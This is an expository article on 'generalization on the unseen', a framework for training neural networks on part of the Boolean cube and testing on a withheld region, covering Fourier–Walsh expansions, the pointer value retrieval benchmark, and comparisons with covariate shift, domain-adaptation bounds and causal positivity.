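# Generalization on the unseen: training on part of the Boolean cube and testing on the withheld part

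## Functions on bits and the benchmark that prompted the setup

Generalization on the unseen, or GOTU, is a formal model of extrapolation in machine learning. A researcher picks a rule that assigns a number to every string of n bits, trains a neural network on strings outside a chosen region, and tests it on strings inside that region. The withheld region might contain every string whose third bit is −1, or every string that starts with two −1s. Because the researcher chose the rule, the right answers on the withheld strings are known. Functions on bits also have a simple algebra, so one can often derive what a given kind of learner will answer there and compare the prediction with real networks. The idea grew out of a benchmark of digit puzzles designed to test whether networks reason or memorize.

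### Functions on bits as polynomials

Bits here take the values +1 and −1 instead of the usual 0 and 1. The standard translation turns 0 into +1 and 1 into −1. With this convention, multiplication computes parity, because a product of ±1 bits is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. The set of all 2^n strings of n such bits is the Boolean cube. For n = 3, these strings are the eight corners of an ordinary cube.

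A monomial is the product of a chosen set of bits, such as x₁x₃. No bit needs to appear twice, since x₁² = 1. There are 2^n sets to choose from, hence 2^n monomials, and one of them is the empty product, the constant 1. Every function that assigns a real number to each string is a weighted sum of these monomials, with only one possible choice of weights:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x)

Here S runs over all sets of positions, χ_S is the product of the bits in S, and f̂(S) is the weight of that product. The sum is the Fourier–Walsh expansion of f, and the weights are its Fourier–Walsh coefficients. O'Donnell (2021) shows by construction that an expansion always exists. For each string, there is a polynomial that equals 1 on that string and 0 on all the others; for (+1, +1, −1) it is ½(1+x₁) · ½(1+x₂) · ½(1−x₃). Multiplying each polynomial by the value of f on its string, adding the results and expanding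 the brackets gives the expansion of f. The expansion is unique because the functions on the cube form a space of 2^n dimensions, and the 2^n monomials that span it must be linearly independent.

The majority of three bits is +1 when at least two of them are +1, and −1 otherwise. Its expansion is

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

On (+1, +1, −1) the bits sum to 1 and their product is −1, so the formula gives ½(1 + 1) = +1. On (−1, −1, −1) the sum is −3 and the product is −1, so it gives ½(−3 + 1) = −1. Without the cubic term, the formula would give ±½ on split votes and ±1½ on unanimous ones, instead of ±1.

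A quicker way to find a single coefficient is to multiply f by the corresponding monomial and average over the whole cube, so f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x). This works because the product of two different monomials averages to zero and a monomial times itself is always 1, which leaves only the coefficient of χ_S. Majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight strings and disagrees on two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. It agrees with x₁x₂x₃ only on the two unanimous strings, so that coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½.

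The average of f(x)² over the cube equals the sum of the squared coefficients (Parseval's identity). For a function whose values are all ±1, the sum must therefore be 1. Majority, for example, has four nonzero coefficients, each with a square of ¼. The identity is most useful when f is the difference between two functions, such as a target and a network. The mean squared difference between them then equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients, so a short list of coefficients can be enough to compute an error over thousands of strings.

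The degree of a function is the number of bits in the largest monomial that has a nonzero coefficient. Majority has degree 3, although three quarters of its squared weight lies on single bits and only one quarter on the cubic term. (The lecture notes of O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, print these two shares as ½ and ½, which is a slip.)

### Training a network and reading off its coefficients

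A network for these tasks takes the n bits as input and returns one real number. Its weights start at random values. Each training step draws a small batch of strings, computes the squared loss, which is the average of (output − target)² over the batch, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Repeating this step with a fresh batch each time is called stochastic gradient descent.

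Whatever its inner workings, a trained network computes a function on the cube, so it has a Fourier–Walsh expansion. To compute a coefficient, one runs the network on every string, multiplies each output by the monomial's value on that string, and averages the products. This is easy for 11 bits, which give 2,048 strings. For much longer strings, one averages over a random sample instead. The calculation needs no target values and includes strings withheld from training, so the coefficients describe the network's behavior on the whole cube. Tracking them during training shows which monomials the network learns first.

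### The pointer benchmark

Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Pointer Value Retrieval* to separate two explanations of why a network does well on new inputs. The network might have memorized its training examples and give each new input the label of a very similar example, or it might have learned the rule that produced the labels. On most datasets, both explanations predict the same test score.

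The benchmark's tasks all use indirection, meaning that one part of the input determines which other part matters. Cognitive neuroscientists regard indirection as a component of human reasoning. In the basic version, the input is a row of 11 digits. The leftmost digit is the pointer, and a value of m selects position m + 2 from the left. If the row starts with a 3 and the fifth digit is a 6, the answer is 6. In harder versions, the pointer selects a window of several neighbouring digits, and a fixed rule combines them, for instance by summing them modulo 10. Under that rule, changing any one digit in the window changes the answer, so copying the label of a similar training example no longer works.

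Even a perfect test score on such a task is weak evidence of reasoning. With a window of three digits, the answer depends on four digits, the pointer and the three in the window, which makes 10,000 combinations. The best architecture Zhang and colleagues tested reached 100% test accuracy at around 500,000 training examples. By then each combination had appeared about fifty times on average, so a lookup table would pass the same test.

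In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs were two-by-two blocks of handwritten digits. The top left digit was the pointer. Values 0 to 3 selected the top right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. Throughout training, the digits 1 to 3 never appeared in the top right corner, 4 to 6 never in the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never in the bottom right. Every digit still appeared somewhere, as did every pointer value, so a learner that applied the rule had all the information it needed. The test blocks contained only the withheld placements. Two standard image networks reached 100% accuracy in training but scored below chance on the test.

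The networks scored below chance because they had learned that a pointer of 0 rules out the answers 1, 2 and 3. When the pointer was 0, the answer was the top right digit, and in training that digit was never 1, 2 or 3.

Networks did much better with a different holdout. Working again with rows of digits, Zhang and colleagues removed certain sequences from the selected window, such as 0, 1, 2 in that order, and in the most severe case all reorderings as well. They then tested only on rows with a removed sequence in the window. Networks scored 100%, but this figure excludes runs that learned slowly and generalized poorly. Zhang and colleagues took the result as a sign that networks can reason, depending on the task's structure, the architecture and the data. It probably matters a good deal that the answers for withheld windows still appeared in training. With sums modulo 10, the withheld window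 (0, 1) has the answer 1, as do many permitted windows, such as (2, 9). In the image experiment, the withheld digit was itself the answer, so training never paired the pointer with it.

### From digits to a single frozen bit

It is hard to say in advance what a network should do on the missing inputs when the benchmark combines digits, images and several kinds of holdout. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), including all four designers of the benchmark, simplified the problem in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*. They removed the images, reasoning that recognizing a digit and applying a rule to it are separate tasks, and replaced the digits with bits.

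Here is one input worked through, in 0s and 1s for the moment. There are 11 bits, the first three form the pointer, windows have length two, and the rule is parity. Read as a binary number, the pointer 000 selects the window that starts at bit 4, 001 the window that starts at bit 5, and so on. Take the string 101 00101110. The pointer 101 is 5 in binary, so the window starts at bit 9. Bits 9 and 10 are both 1, and their parity is 0. In ±1 notation the window is (−1, −1) and the product is +1, the same answer. Now flip only the first bit of the string. The pointer becomes 001, the window moves to bits 5 and 6, which are 0 and 1, and the answer changes to 1. (A pointer of 111 selects a window that starts at the last bit and has no room for a second one. Abbe and colleagues mostly let such windows run short.)

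A four-bit version is small enough to write out as a polynomial. The pointer is x₁; at +1 it selects x₂ and x₃, at −1 it selects x₃ and x₄, and the rule is again parity:

f(x) = ½(1+x₁)x₂x₃ + ½(1−x₁)x₃x₄ = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

The factor ½(1+x₁) is 1 when the pointer is +1 and 0 when it is −1, so it switches the first window on or off. The factor ½(1−x₁) does the opposite for the other window. The function has degree 3, and its four squared coefficients are each ¼ and sum to 1, consistent with Parseval's identity.

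Abbe and colleagues simplified the benchmark's holdout by freezing one bit instead of removing digits or sequences from windows. In every training string that bit is +1 and the other bits are fair coin flips. At test time the frozen bit becomes a coin flip too. They called this the canonical holdout. Freezing x₂ in the four-bit example removes half of the 16 strings. The window (x₂, x₃) then never contains (−1, +1) or (−1, −1), but the window (x₃, x₄) still takes all four combinations. Abbe and colleagues thought this kept the point of the original because it still tests whether a trained network will apply patterns from other windows to the window that lacks them. The simpler holdout also let them predict the error. If a network builds its answer from monomials of the lowest possible degree, its error equals the Boolean influence of the frozen bit, a standard measure of how much a function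 depends on one of its inputs.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio, Aryo Lotfi and Kevin Rizk, 2023) went beyond freezing one bit and allowed the withheld region to be any part of the cube. It also gave the setup its name. The region can be, for example, the strings whose first three bits are all −1, which make up an eighth of the cube, or the strings in which the product of those three bits is −1, which make up half the cube although no single bit is frozen. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) published an extended version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

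They cared about missing regions because arithmetic and logic have too many valid inputs, combined in too many ways, for a training set to represent them all. In addition, for example, there are about 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers. The chance that a random pair produces a carry that starts in the units column and passes through all nineteen other columns, each with digits that add up to nine, is less than one in 10^19. A random sample will lack these sums even though nobody withheld them, yet a person who knows how to add still gets them right. Deliberately withholding a region reproduces this situation on a scale where every string can be checked.

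Researchers now use the setup to test new architectures. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, call it a stress test for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In one task, the network must compute the product of two bits, with every string in which both are −1 withheld from training. A standard transformer got every seen string right and every withheld string wrong in all five runs. Ma and colleagues then added an attention mask, a set of adjustable numbers initially set to favour interaction between the two relevant bits, and accuracy on the withheld strings rose to 100%. They had to know beforehand which bits interact to design the mask.

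## Training on one region of the cube and testing on the withheld one

The formal setup starts from a definition that covers any mismatch between training and test data. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be two probability distributions over strings of n bits, and let f be the target. A learner receives m strings drawn independently from μ₁, together with the value of f on each, and returns a function f̃. In the terms of Abbe and colleagues, the learner has (μ₁, μ₂, m, ε)-generalization if

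E[ℓ(f̃(X), f(X))] ≤ ε.

Here X is a new string drawn from μ₂, and ℓ is a loss, usually the squared difference. The average E is over both X and the m training strings, because f̃ depends on the training strings. When μ₁ = μ₂, this is the ordinary generalization error.

In GOTU, both distributions come from a single distribution μ on the cube. The test distribution is μ itself. The training distribution is μ restricted to the seen region, so strings in the withheld region U have probability zero and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. Training and test data therefore lack overlap, the condition that every possible test input has positive probability in training. Abbe and colleagues take μ to be uniform, which they consider a natural first case for arithmetic and logic. They also assume that the learner makes no errors on the seen region. Seen strings then add nothing to the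 test loss, and it is enough to score the withheld ones:

GOTU(f, f̃, U) = the average of ℓ(f̃(x), f(x)) over all x in U.

In this notation, the canonical holdout withholds every string with x_k = −1, for one chosen position k. In 2022, Abbe and colleagues defined its error as an average over a class of targets as well as over strings, because the learner was not supposed to know in advance which bits belonged to the window. Averaging over targets is unnecessary for networks that treat all input positions alike, so they stated the error for a single target in that case.

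### What the idealizations remove

In statistical learning theory, test error has three sources. Approximation error arises when no setting of the network's weights computes the target function. Estimation error arises when the training sample doesn't fully represent the distribution it was drawn from. Optimization error arises when the training algorithm doesn't find the best available weights.

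The GOTU setting has no approximation error because it assumes a network large enough to fit the target on the seen region, and no estimation error because the network trains on every seen string. Abbe and colleagues call what remains a pure optimization problem. Many functions match the target on all seen strings but differ on U. Training produces one of them, and the GOTU error measures how far that function is from the target on U. The learned function still depends on the random initial weights, so they ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

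Experiments meet these assumptions only approximately. With 15 bits the cube has 32,768 strings, few enough to generate all the seen ones, but Abbe and colleagues stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01, not when it reached zero. In a task with 40 bits and a quarter of the cube withheld, they trained on a random 32,768 of the roughly 8 × 10¹¹ seen strings. Three of their four kinds of network leaned towards the lower-degree answer about as much as with 15 bits. The result for the fourth changed, but in the direction that theory predicts for a larger n. Sampling so little of the seen region seems to have done little harm.

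Networks sometimes cannot fit the seen region perfectly. On a target built from cyclic triples of bits, the standard transformers of Ma and colleagues averaged 93.6% accuracy on seen strings and 4.1% on withheld ones. Some of the errors on withheld strings may occur because the network only partly learned the rule on the seen region, but this probably explains little of such a large gap.

### Missing patterns and missing strings

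Any training set smaller than the cube leaves some strings out. To distinguish a missing region from strings that were just never sampled, Abbe and colleagues use a target that depends on only P of the n bits. It has the form f(x) = h(x_I), where I is a set of P positions and x_I is the part of the string at those positions. They then choose a set U* of forbidden patterns for these P bits, and define U as the set of all strings x whose x_I lies in U*. The other n − P bits vary freely in training and at test time.

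A random sample of 32,768 strings, drawn with repetition from the 15-bit cube, will miss about 37% of the cube. But each of the four combinations of the first two bits will occur about 8,192 times, so if the target depends only on those two bits, the sample is enough to determine it. Withholding every string that starts with (−1, −1) removes only 25% of the cube, but then no amount of training data will contain that combination.

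Abbe and colleagues also used the limit on P in their proof of which function training selects in a random features model, a network in which only the last layer learns. The proof describes what happens as n grows while P stays fixed. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, kept the assumption that the model has access to the whole training distribution but let U be any proper subset of the input space. They could drop the limit on P because they instead kept n fixed and let the random weights shrink towards zero. Some experiments also exceed the limit on P. For example, one target used by Abbe and colleagues is a sum of 15 products of three neighbouring bits, and it depends on all 15 bits of the input.

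### Kinds of withheld region

Five kinds of region cover most of the work on Boolean targets. The examples here have three bits, so the cube has eight strings.

| Withheld region | Example | Strings left for training | Missing share in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen bit | x₁ = −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| k frozen bits | x₁ = −1 or x₂ = −1 | 2 | 1 − 2^(−k) |
| One forbidden combination of k bits | x₁ = x₂ = −1 | 6 | 2^(−k) |
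| A forbidden product | x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| More than r bits equal to −1 | r = 1 | 4 | 1 − [C(n,0) + … + C(n,r)]/2^n |

(C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of n positions.)

Freezing two bits at +1 removes much more of the cube than forbidding them to be −1 together, because it also excludes (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) from training. As the number of frozen bits k grows, the withheld share approaches the whole cube. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) uses this kind of region to represent inputs that get larger. Every input has N bits, but in training the bits after position N₀ stay at +1. With N₀ = 10 and N = 20, the training data cover one string in 1,024.

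Forbidding a combination of input values can hide the operation the network is supposed to learn. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, the target is x₁x₂ and at least one of the two factors is always 1 in the training data, so every multiplication in the data is by 1. For ±1 bits, this is the same as withholding (−1, −1). Zhang and colleagues had earlier used a holdout of this type when they removed digit sequences from a window, but their forbidden sequence applied to whichever positions the pointer selected.

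If the training set forbids x₁x₂x₃ = −1, the seen strings are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). Each bit is still +1 half the time, and each pair of bits still takes all four combinations equally often, so the missing half of the cube is noticeable only when all three bits are checked together. The smallest case forbids x₁x₂ = −1, which amounts to two voters who always vote the same way. Abbe and colleagues give a similar example as motivation, in which a network learns a voting rule from a polarized electorate and must then apply it to an unpolarized one.

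Limiting the number of −1s is a way to study length generalization, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. A bit equal to +1 leaves a product unchanged, much like padding, so the number of −1s acts as length. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on the product of all 15 bits with limits of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. By the formula in the table, these limits withhold about 70%, 50%, 30%, 15% and 6% of the cube. Whether an input falls in such a region depends on every bit, so this setup meets the general definition of GOTU but meets the version with few bits only if P = n.

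If the target in the three-bit example with r = 1 is the majority function, all four seen strings have the label +1, because each has at most one −1. A network that outputs +1 for every input fits the training data perfectly and gets all four withheld strings wrong. But flipping every bit of a string flips its majority and turns each withheld string into a seen one, so a learner with this symmetry built in would get all four right. Abbe and colleagues chose some of their regions with such symmetries in mind, and others where the target has none, to find out which functions networks tend to learn when the training data don't determine the withheld values.

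### Converting between error figures

Abbe and colleagues halved the squared loss in 2022 and averaged it over the whole cube. Their later definition averages the full squared loss over U alone. If the learner fits the seen region perfectly, the two figures are related by

half-square error on the cube = ½ · s · GOTU error,

where s is the missing share of the cube. The factor ½ comes from halving the loss, and s appears because the seen strings contribute zeros to the average over the cube. With one frozen bit, s = ½, so the GOTU error is four times the half-square error. Abbe and colleagues give this conversion in a footnote. The factor of four does not carry over to every other region. It is eight for a forbidden combination of two bits and sixteen for a forbidden combination of three.

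If a network trained on the four-bit pointer function with x₂ frozen at +1 learns the frozen function, it computes the target with +1 in place of x₂. When x₂ = −1 and the pointer x₁ is +1, the target is −x₃ and the network outputs x₃, so the squared difference is 4. When x₁ = −1, the window does not contain x₂, so the target and output agree. The GOTU error, which is the average squared difference over the withheld half of the cube, is therefore 2. Over the whole cube the average is 1, and halving it gives ½.

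If the learned function takes only the values ±1, each mistake has a squared error of 4, so the GOTU error is four times the fraction of withheld strings that the network gets wrong. With one frozen bit, the half-square error on the cube then equals that fraction. In the pointer example, the network gets half of the withheld strings wrong, so the half-square error is ½.

The later paper also contains figures that match neither convention. Its lower bound for length generalization uses the full squared loss averaged over the whole cube. An experiment in which a combination of three bits was missing and a transformer had an error of 8.14 apparently does too. The function that Abbe and colleagues expected the network to learn differs from the target by 8 on every withheld string, so its squared error averages 64 over U. Since U is one eighth of the cube, the average over the cube is 8, or 4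 after halving. Only 8 is close to the reported 8.14.

### Borderline cases

If even one string from the withheld region is in the training data, the formal definition no longer applies, because the combination that U* was supposed to exclude now occurs. Abbe and colleagues speak informally of regions that training data "barely" cover, but their definition and theorems require that the training data contain nothing from the withheld region.

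The effect on a network can be much smaller than the change in the definition suggests. Take the target x₁x₂ on 15 bits, with (−1, −1) withheld. The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 is correct on all 24,576 seen strings and gives −3 instead of +1 on the withheld ones. If one withheld string entered the training set, a learner that relied only on the first two bits could get the missing value from it. But a network that still gave −3 would have a squared error of 16 on that string, which would raise the average training loss by less than 0.001. It could be wrong about fifteen such strings and still have a loss below 0.01, the level at which Abbe and colleagues accepted a network as trained.

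Somewhat more examples can make a big difference, at least on other kinds of data. *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026) reports on networks trained on physical theories with a low central charge, a number attached to each theory, and tested on theories with higher values. Retraining with added examples from the test range, equal in number to 1% of the original training set, brought accuracy to around 97%. In the 15-bit task, 1% would be about 246 strings, many more than a few stray examples.

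Random sampling from the whole cube falls outside GOTU because no region is withheld, so the training and test distributions are the same. Any difficulty comes from having too few samples or from the training algorithm. For example, Abbe and colleagues found that a standard fully connected network failed to learn the product of 30 bits from as many as 100,000 random strings. The network failed on new strings, though any of them could have appeared in the training data.

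Random sampling can allow a statistical guarantee. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) measures error under the uniform distribution on the cube and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For a finite class of functions, a large enough sample makes it likely that every function in the class has nearly the same error on the sample as on the distribution that produced it. The analysis extends to any distribution μ, but it then bounds the error under μ. If μ gives the withheld region probability zero, two functions that differ only there have the same error under μ, however large the sample.

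At the other extreme, U can be a single string, such as the one in which all 15 bits are −1. If a network answers +1 there and the right answer is −1, the GOTU error is 4, the highest possible for outputs of ±1, while the half-square error on the cube is about 0.00006. Which figure is more informative depends on whether that string matters. Singling out the string takes all 15 bits, so P = n, and a missing pattern is the same as a missing string. A random sample that happened to include every other string would contain the same inputs as a training set from which someone had deliberately removed this one.

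## How the setup differs from covariate shift

In GOTU, the inputs change between training and test but the target stays the same. Statisticians have long studied such changes as covariate shift, a term that goes back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Under covariate shift, training and test inputs have different distributions, but any given input has the same label, or the same probability of each label, in both. In spam filtering, a typical case, a new user receives different email from the users whose messages trained the filter, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

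By this definition GOTU is covariate shift, but the term also has a stricter meaning. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) defines covariate shift by the shared labels alone, then describes a common strengthening that adds the overlap condition. Every withheld string violates that condition, so under the stricter meaning GOTU is a different problem. Abbe and colleagues call GOTU an extremal case of distribution shift, which fits either usage.

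There is a good argument for the stricter meaning. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that probability theory leaves the distribution of labels arbitrary at inputs that have probability zero. The training distribution alone therefore does not define the label of a withheld string, so the claim that this label stays the same at test time has no meaning. GOTU avoids this problem because the researcher chooses the target on the whole cube before withholding part of it. This makes the claim meaningful and true, but the learner has no access to the full target.

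### Weighting the training examples

The standard remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting. Each training input x gets the weight w(x) = μ₂(x)/μ₁(x), its test probability divided by its training probability. Inputs that are rare in training but common at test time then count for more. If L(x) is the loss on input x, the average test loss is

Σ μ₂(x) L(x) = Σ μ₁(x) w(x) L(x),

so a weighted average over training data estimates the loss on test data.

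An example from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues shows how much weighting the training inputs can help. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and test inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The learner may only pick a cut-off and answer 1 to its left and 0 to its right. Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, which is wrong only on the 10% of training inputs above 0.9, but all the test inputs fall in that range. Weights of 10 above 0.9 and zero below move the cut-off to 1, where the test error is zero.

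To see what happens as overlap disappears, let bit x_k equal −1 with probability p in training and ½ at test time, with all other bits fair coin flips throughout. A string with x_k = −1 has the weight 1/(2p), and a string with x_k = +1 has the weight 1/(2(1−p)). The weights average 1, and their mean square is

p · 1/(4p²) + (1−p) · 1/(4(1−p)²) = 1/(4p) + 1/(4(1−p)) = 1/(4p(1−p)).

A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of training strings by this mean square to get the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of strings from the test distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. It equals 4p(1−p) times the real sample size. At p = 0.01, the effective sample size of 100,000 training strings is about 4,000. About 1,000 of the training strings have x_k = −1 and a weight of 50 each, so a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot.

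The last column of the table gives the average number of random training strings one must draw from a 15-bit cube before every string with x_k = −1 has appeared at least once.

| p | Weight when x_k = −1 | Effective share of the sample | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.34 million |
| 0.1 | 5 | 36% | 1.7 million |
| 0.01 | 50 | 4% | 17 million |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.4% | 170 million |
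| 0 | does not exist | not defined | no number is enough |

For any p above 0, enough data will determine the target, and often far less is needed than the last column suggests. If the target depends only on x_k and one other bit, a thousand strings at p = 0.01 will contain each of the two combinations with x_k = −1 about five times. At p = 0, the learner never gets a label for any string with x_k = −1, however long it trains.

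Software may not flag this problem. At p = 0 the weight ½/0 is undefined, but it applies only to strings that never occur in training. Every training string has weight ½, so a program that computes weights only for those strings will run normally, halve the loss on each one, and learn the same function as it would without weights. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average ½ instead of 1, because the withheld strings have the other half of the test probability.

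People often have to estimate the weights from samples because they don't know the two distributions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a least-squares estimator still has a well-defined objective when some test inputs lie outside the training support. The values it returns for those inputs are extrapolations from the fitted model.

Even with overlap, weighting would help little in the GOTU setting. It helped in the cut-off example because no cut-off could fit all the training labels, so reducing errors on some inputs meant accepting errors on others. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits Shimodaira with the first analysis of the opposite case, in which the model can represent the true rule. The true rule then minimizes the expected loss under every input distribution, with or without weights. This applies to GOTU, which assumes networks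 large enough to represent the target. At p = 0, the target still minimizes the training loss, but so does every other interpolator, because they all have zero training loss whatever the weights.

### A bound on the test error

A second approach puts a limit on how much worse a classifier can do at test time. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They don't require the labelling rule to stay the same. For any function in a chosen class, they prove that

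test error ≤ training error + ½d + λ.

Error here is the fraction of wrong answers, and for GOTU the test error is averaged over the whole cube. The divergence d compares the two input distributions using pairs of functions in the class. Each pair has some probability of disagreeing on a training input and some probability of disagreeing on a test input, and d is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and test error that any single function in the class achieves.

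To prove the bound, let h* be the function that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of h* plus the probability that h and h* disagree on a test input. That probability is at most ½d larger than the probability that they disagree on a training input, which is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

When one bit is frozen in training, a class rich enough to fit any labels contains two functions that agree on every seen string and disagree on every withheld one. Their disagreement rate is 0 in training and ½ at test time, a gap of ½. No pair can have a larger gap because half of the test distribution is the training distribution, so d = 1 and the divergence term is ½. Since the class contains the target, λ is zero, and an interpolator has no training error, so the bound is ½.

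With one frozen bit, an interpolator that gets every withheld string wrong has a test error of exactly ½ on the cube. This equals the bound, so the bound is tight but rules out no interpolator. For other withheld regions the bound is s, the withheld share of the cube, which again allows every withheld string to be wrong. A cruder version, also by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, replaces ½d with the total difference between the two distributions. With one frozen bit that difference is 1, so the cruder bound allows even a classifier that is wrong on the whole cube.

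Using a smaller class doesn't necessarily help. The constant 1 and the frozen bit x_k agree on all seen strings and disagree on half of the cube, so any class that contains both already has a divergence term of ½. If every function in the class ignores x_k, any two of them disagree equally often in training and at test time, so d = 0, but λ can be large. For the four-bit pointer function with x₂ frozen, this class has λ = ¼. The frozen function attains the bound, since it is wrong on half of the withheld strings and hence on a quarter of the cube. However, computing λ requires the labels of the withheld strings.

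The cruder bound has a similar problem with its term for the average difference between the training rule and the test rule. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that nobody can estimate this term when some test inputs lie outside the training support, because the training distribution doesn't determine a rule for them. In GOTU the term is zero, but only because the researcher set up the task that way.

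### Test inputs without labels

In 2022, Abbe and colleagues compared their setting with this bound and stressed that they give the learner no data from the test distribution. Unlabelled test inputs would have made little difference. In GOTU, anyone can write down the withheld strings, and even knowing the test distribution exactly does not help the learner.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a learner that receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs. In one construction, the training inputs are the odd-numbered points along a line, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered points between them. Two rules both label the odd points 0, but one labels every even point 1 and the other labels every even point 0. The learner receives the same data under both rules. Any answer it gives at an even point is right under one rule and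 wrong under the other, so its test errors under the two rules add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more.

The two sets of points can be arbitrarily close together, and both rules satisfy covariate shift in the looser sense. So covariate shift and a small divergence together do not guarantee success. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use a second construction to show that covariate shift and a small λ don't guarantee it either. By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small λ together are enough, even without covariate shift.

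On the cube, the argument needs no special construction. For any ±1-valued target, there is a second target that agrees with it on every training string and has the opposite sign on every withheld string. Both targets give the learner the same training data and test inputs, so the error rates of any learner with ±1 outputs on the withheld region add up to 1 across the two targets.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that their examples would still hold if the missing points had a very small probability p in training instead of zero. This is right for a given sample size, because the learner will probably not see those points. But p = 0 differs from small p, since with small p the points would appear in a large enough sample. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) similarly shows that, without strong prior knowledge about the task, guarantees under covariate shift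 require a prohibitively large training sample.

Prior knowledge can make unlabelled test inputs useful. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) model this knowledge as a probability distribution over combinations of training distribution, test distribution and labelling rule. With unlimited data, the learner knows both input distributions and the rule on the training support. Elsewhere, it does best by choosing the most probable label for each test input, given the prior and what it has learned. If every ±1-valued function on the cube is equally probable beforehand, both labels remain equally likely on each withheld string. With one frozen bit, even the best learner then has an expected error rate of ½ on the withheld half and ¼ on the whole cube.

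In one example from Dong and colleagues, the learner can use unlabelled test inputs to find the boundary between two labels. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, of unknown slope. The training inputs lie on a vertical line segment centred on the origin, and the test inputs lie on a parallel segment to its right. The training labels show which side of the boundary has which label, but not its slope. But the learner also knows that the boundary passes through the middle of the test segment, and it can find that point from unlabelled test inputs. With enough of them, it makes no errors. In GOTU, by contrast, the test distribution is uniform on the cube for every possible target, so knowing it does not help the learner choose between targets.

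The two-rules argument also limits what a test can detect. *Learning to Test* (2026) considers systems observed under one set of conditions and then used under others. If a stable and an unstable system behave identically under the observed conditions, no statistical test on those observations can distinguish them. A test that flags the stable system at most 5% of the time will therefore flag the unstable one no more often than that. Similarly, in GOTU, no check on the training data can show whether a network that fits them also matches the target on the withheld strings.

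### Missing treatments in causal inference

Researchers in causal inference have the same problem and call the overlap condition positivity. To estimate a treatment's average effect, they compare outcomes with and without it, so every kind of subject needs some chance of being in either group. If a trial never gives a drug to people over 80, its data contain no outcomes for treated people of that age. A study can also leave out some kinds of subject entirely. *Designing Randomized Experiments to Predict Unit-Specific Treatment Effects* (2023) gives the example of a study that includes only urban areas, which makes the type of area a frozen coordinate, so the study cannot estimate how the effect differs in rural areas.

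*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that, unless one restricts the possible distributions, there are studies without overlap in which the data do not determine the treatment effect. This result was probably already well known, but the paper includes a proof because no explicit reference turned up. The literature calls the case p = 0 a structural violation of positivity, meaning that some combination cannot occur, and the case of small p a practical violation, meaning that the combination is rare.

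When overlap fails, researchers usually trim the population to the subjects for whom it holds and estimate the effect only for them. Doing this in GOTU would mean testing only on seen strings, but GOTU is meant to measure generalization to unseen ones.

Another response is to report a range. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives bounds on the average effect, with a width proportional to the share of subjects without overlap. A similar calculation on the cube bounds the average of a ±1-valued target over all strings. If one bit is frozen, the average over the seen half is known and the average over the withheld half lies between −1 and +1, so the overall average lies in a range of width 1. If only one combination of three bits is missing, the width is ¼. Such a range can be useful for an average, but both labels remain possible for any single withheld string.

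Extra assumptions can narrow the range. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) assumes that the expected outcome cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the inputs change (a Lipschitz condition), so outcomes in the observed region limit the possible outcomes nearby. Under a structural violation, the method gives an interval that contains every value compatible with the data and the assumption. Under a practical violation, the data would in principle determine a single value, but the method still reports an interval to avoid relying on very sparse data.

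On the cube, the corresponding assumption would limit how much the target can change when one bit flips. If one bit is frozen during training and the limit is 0.2, copying the value of each withheld string's seen neighbour gives an error of at most 0.2. The assumption doesn't help with ±1-valued targets, however. Unless such a target is constant, some single-bit flip changes it by 2, so the limit must be at least 2. A withheld string whose seen neighbour has the label +1 could then have either label.

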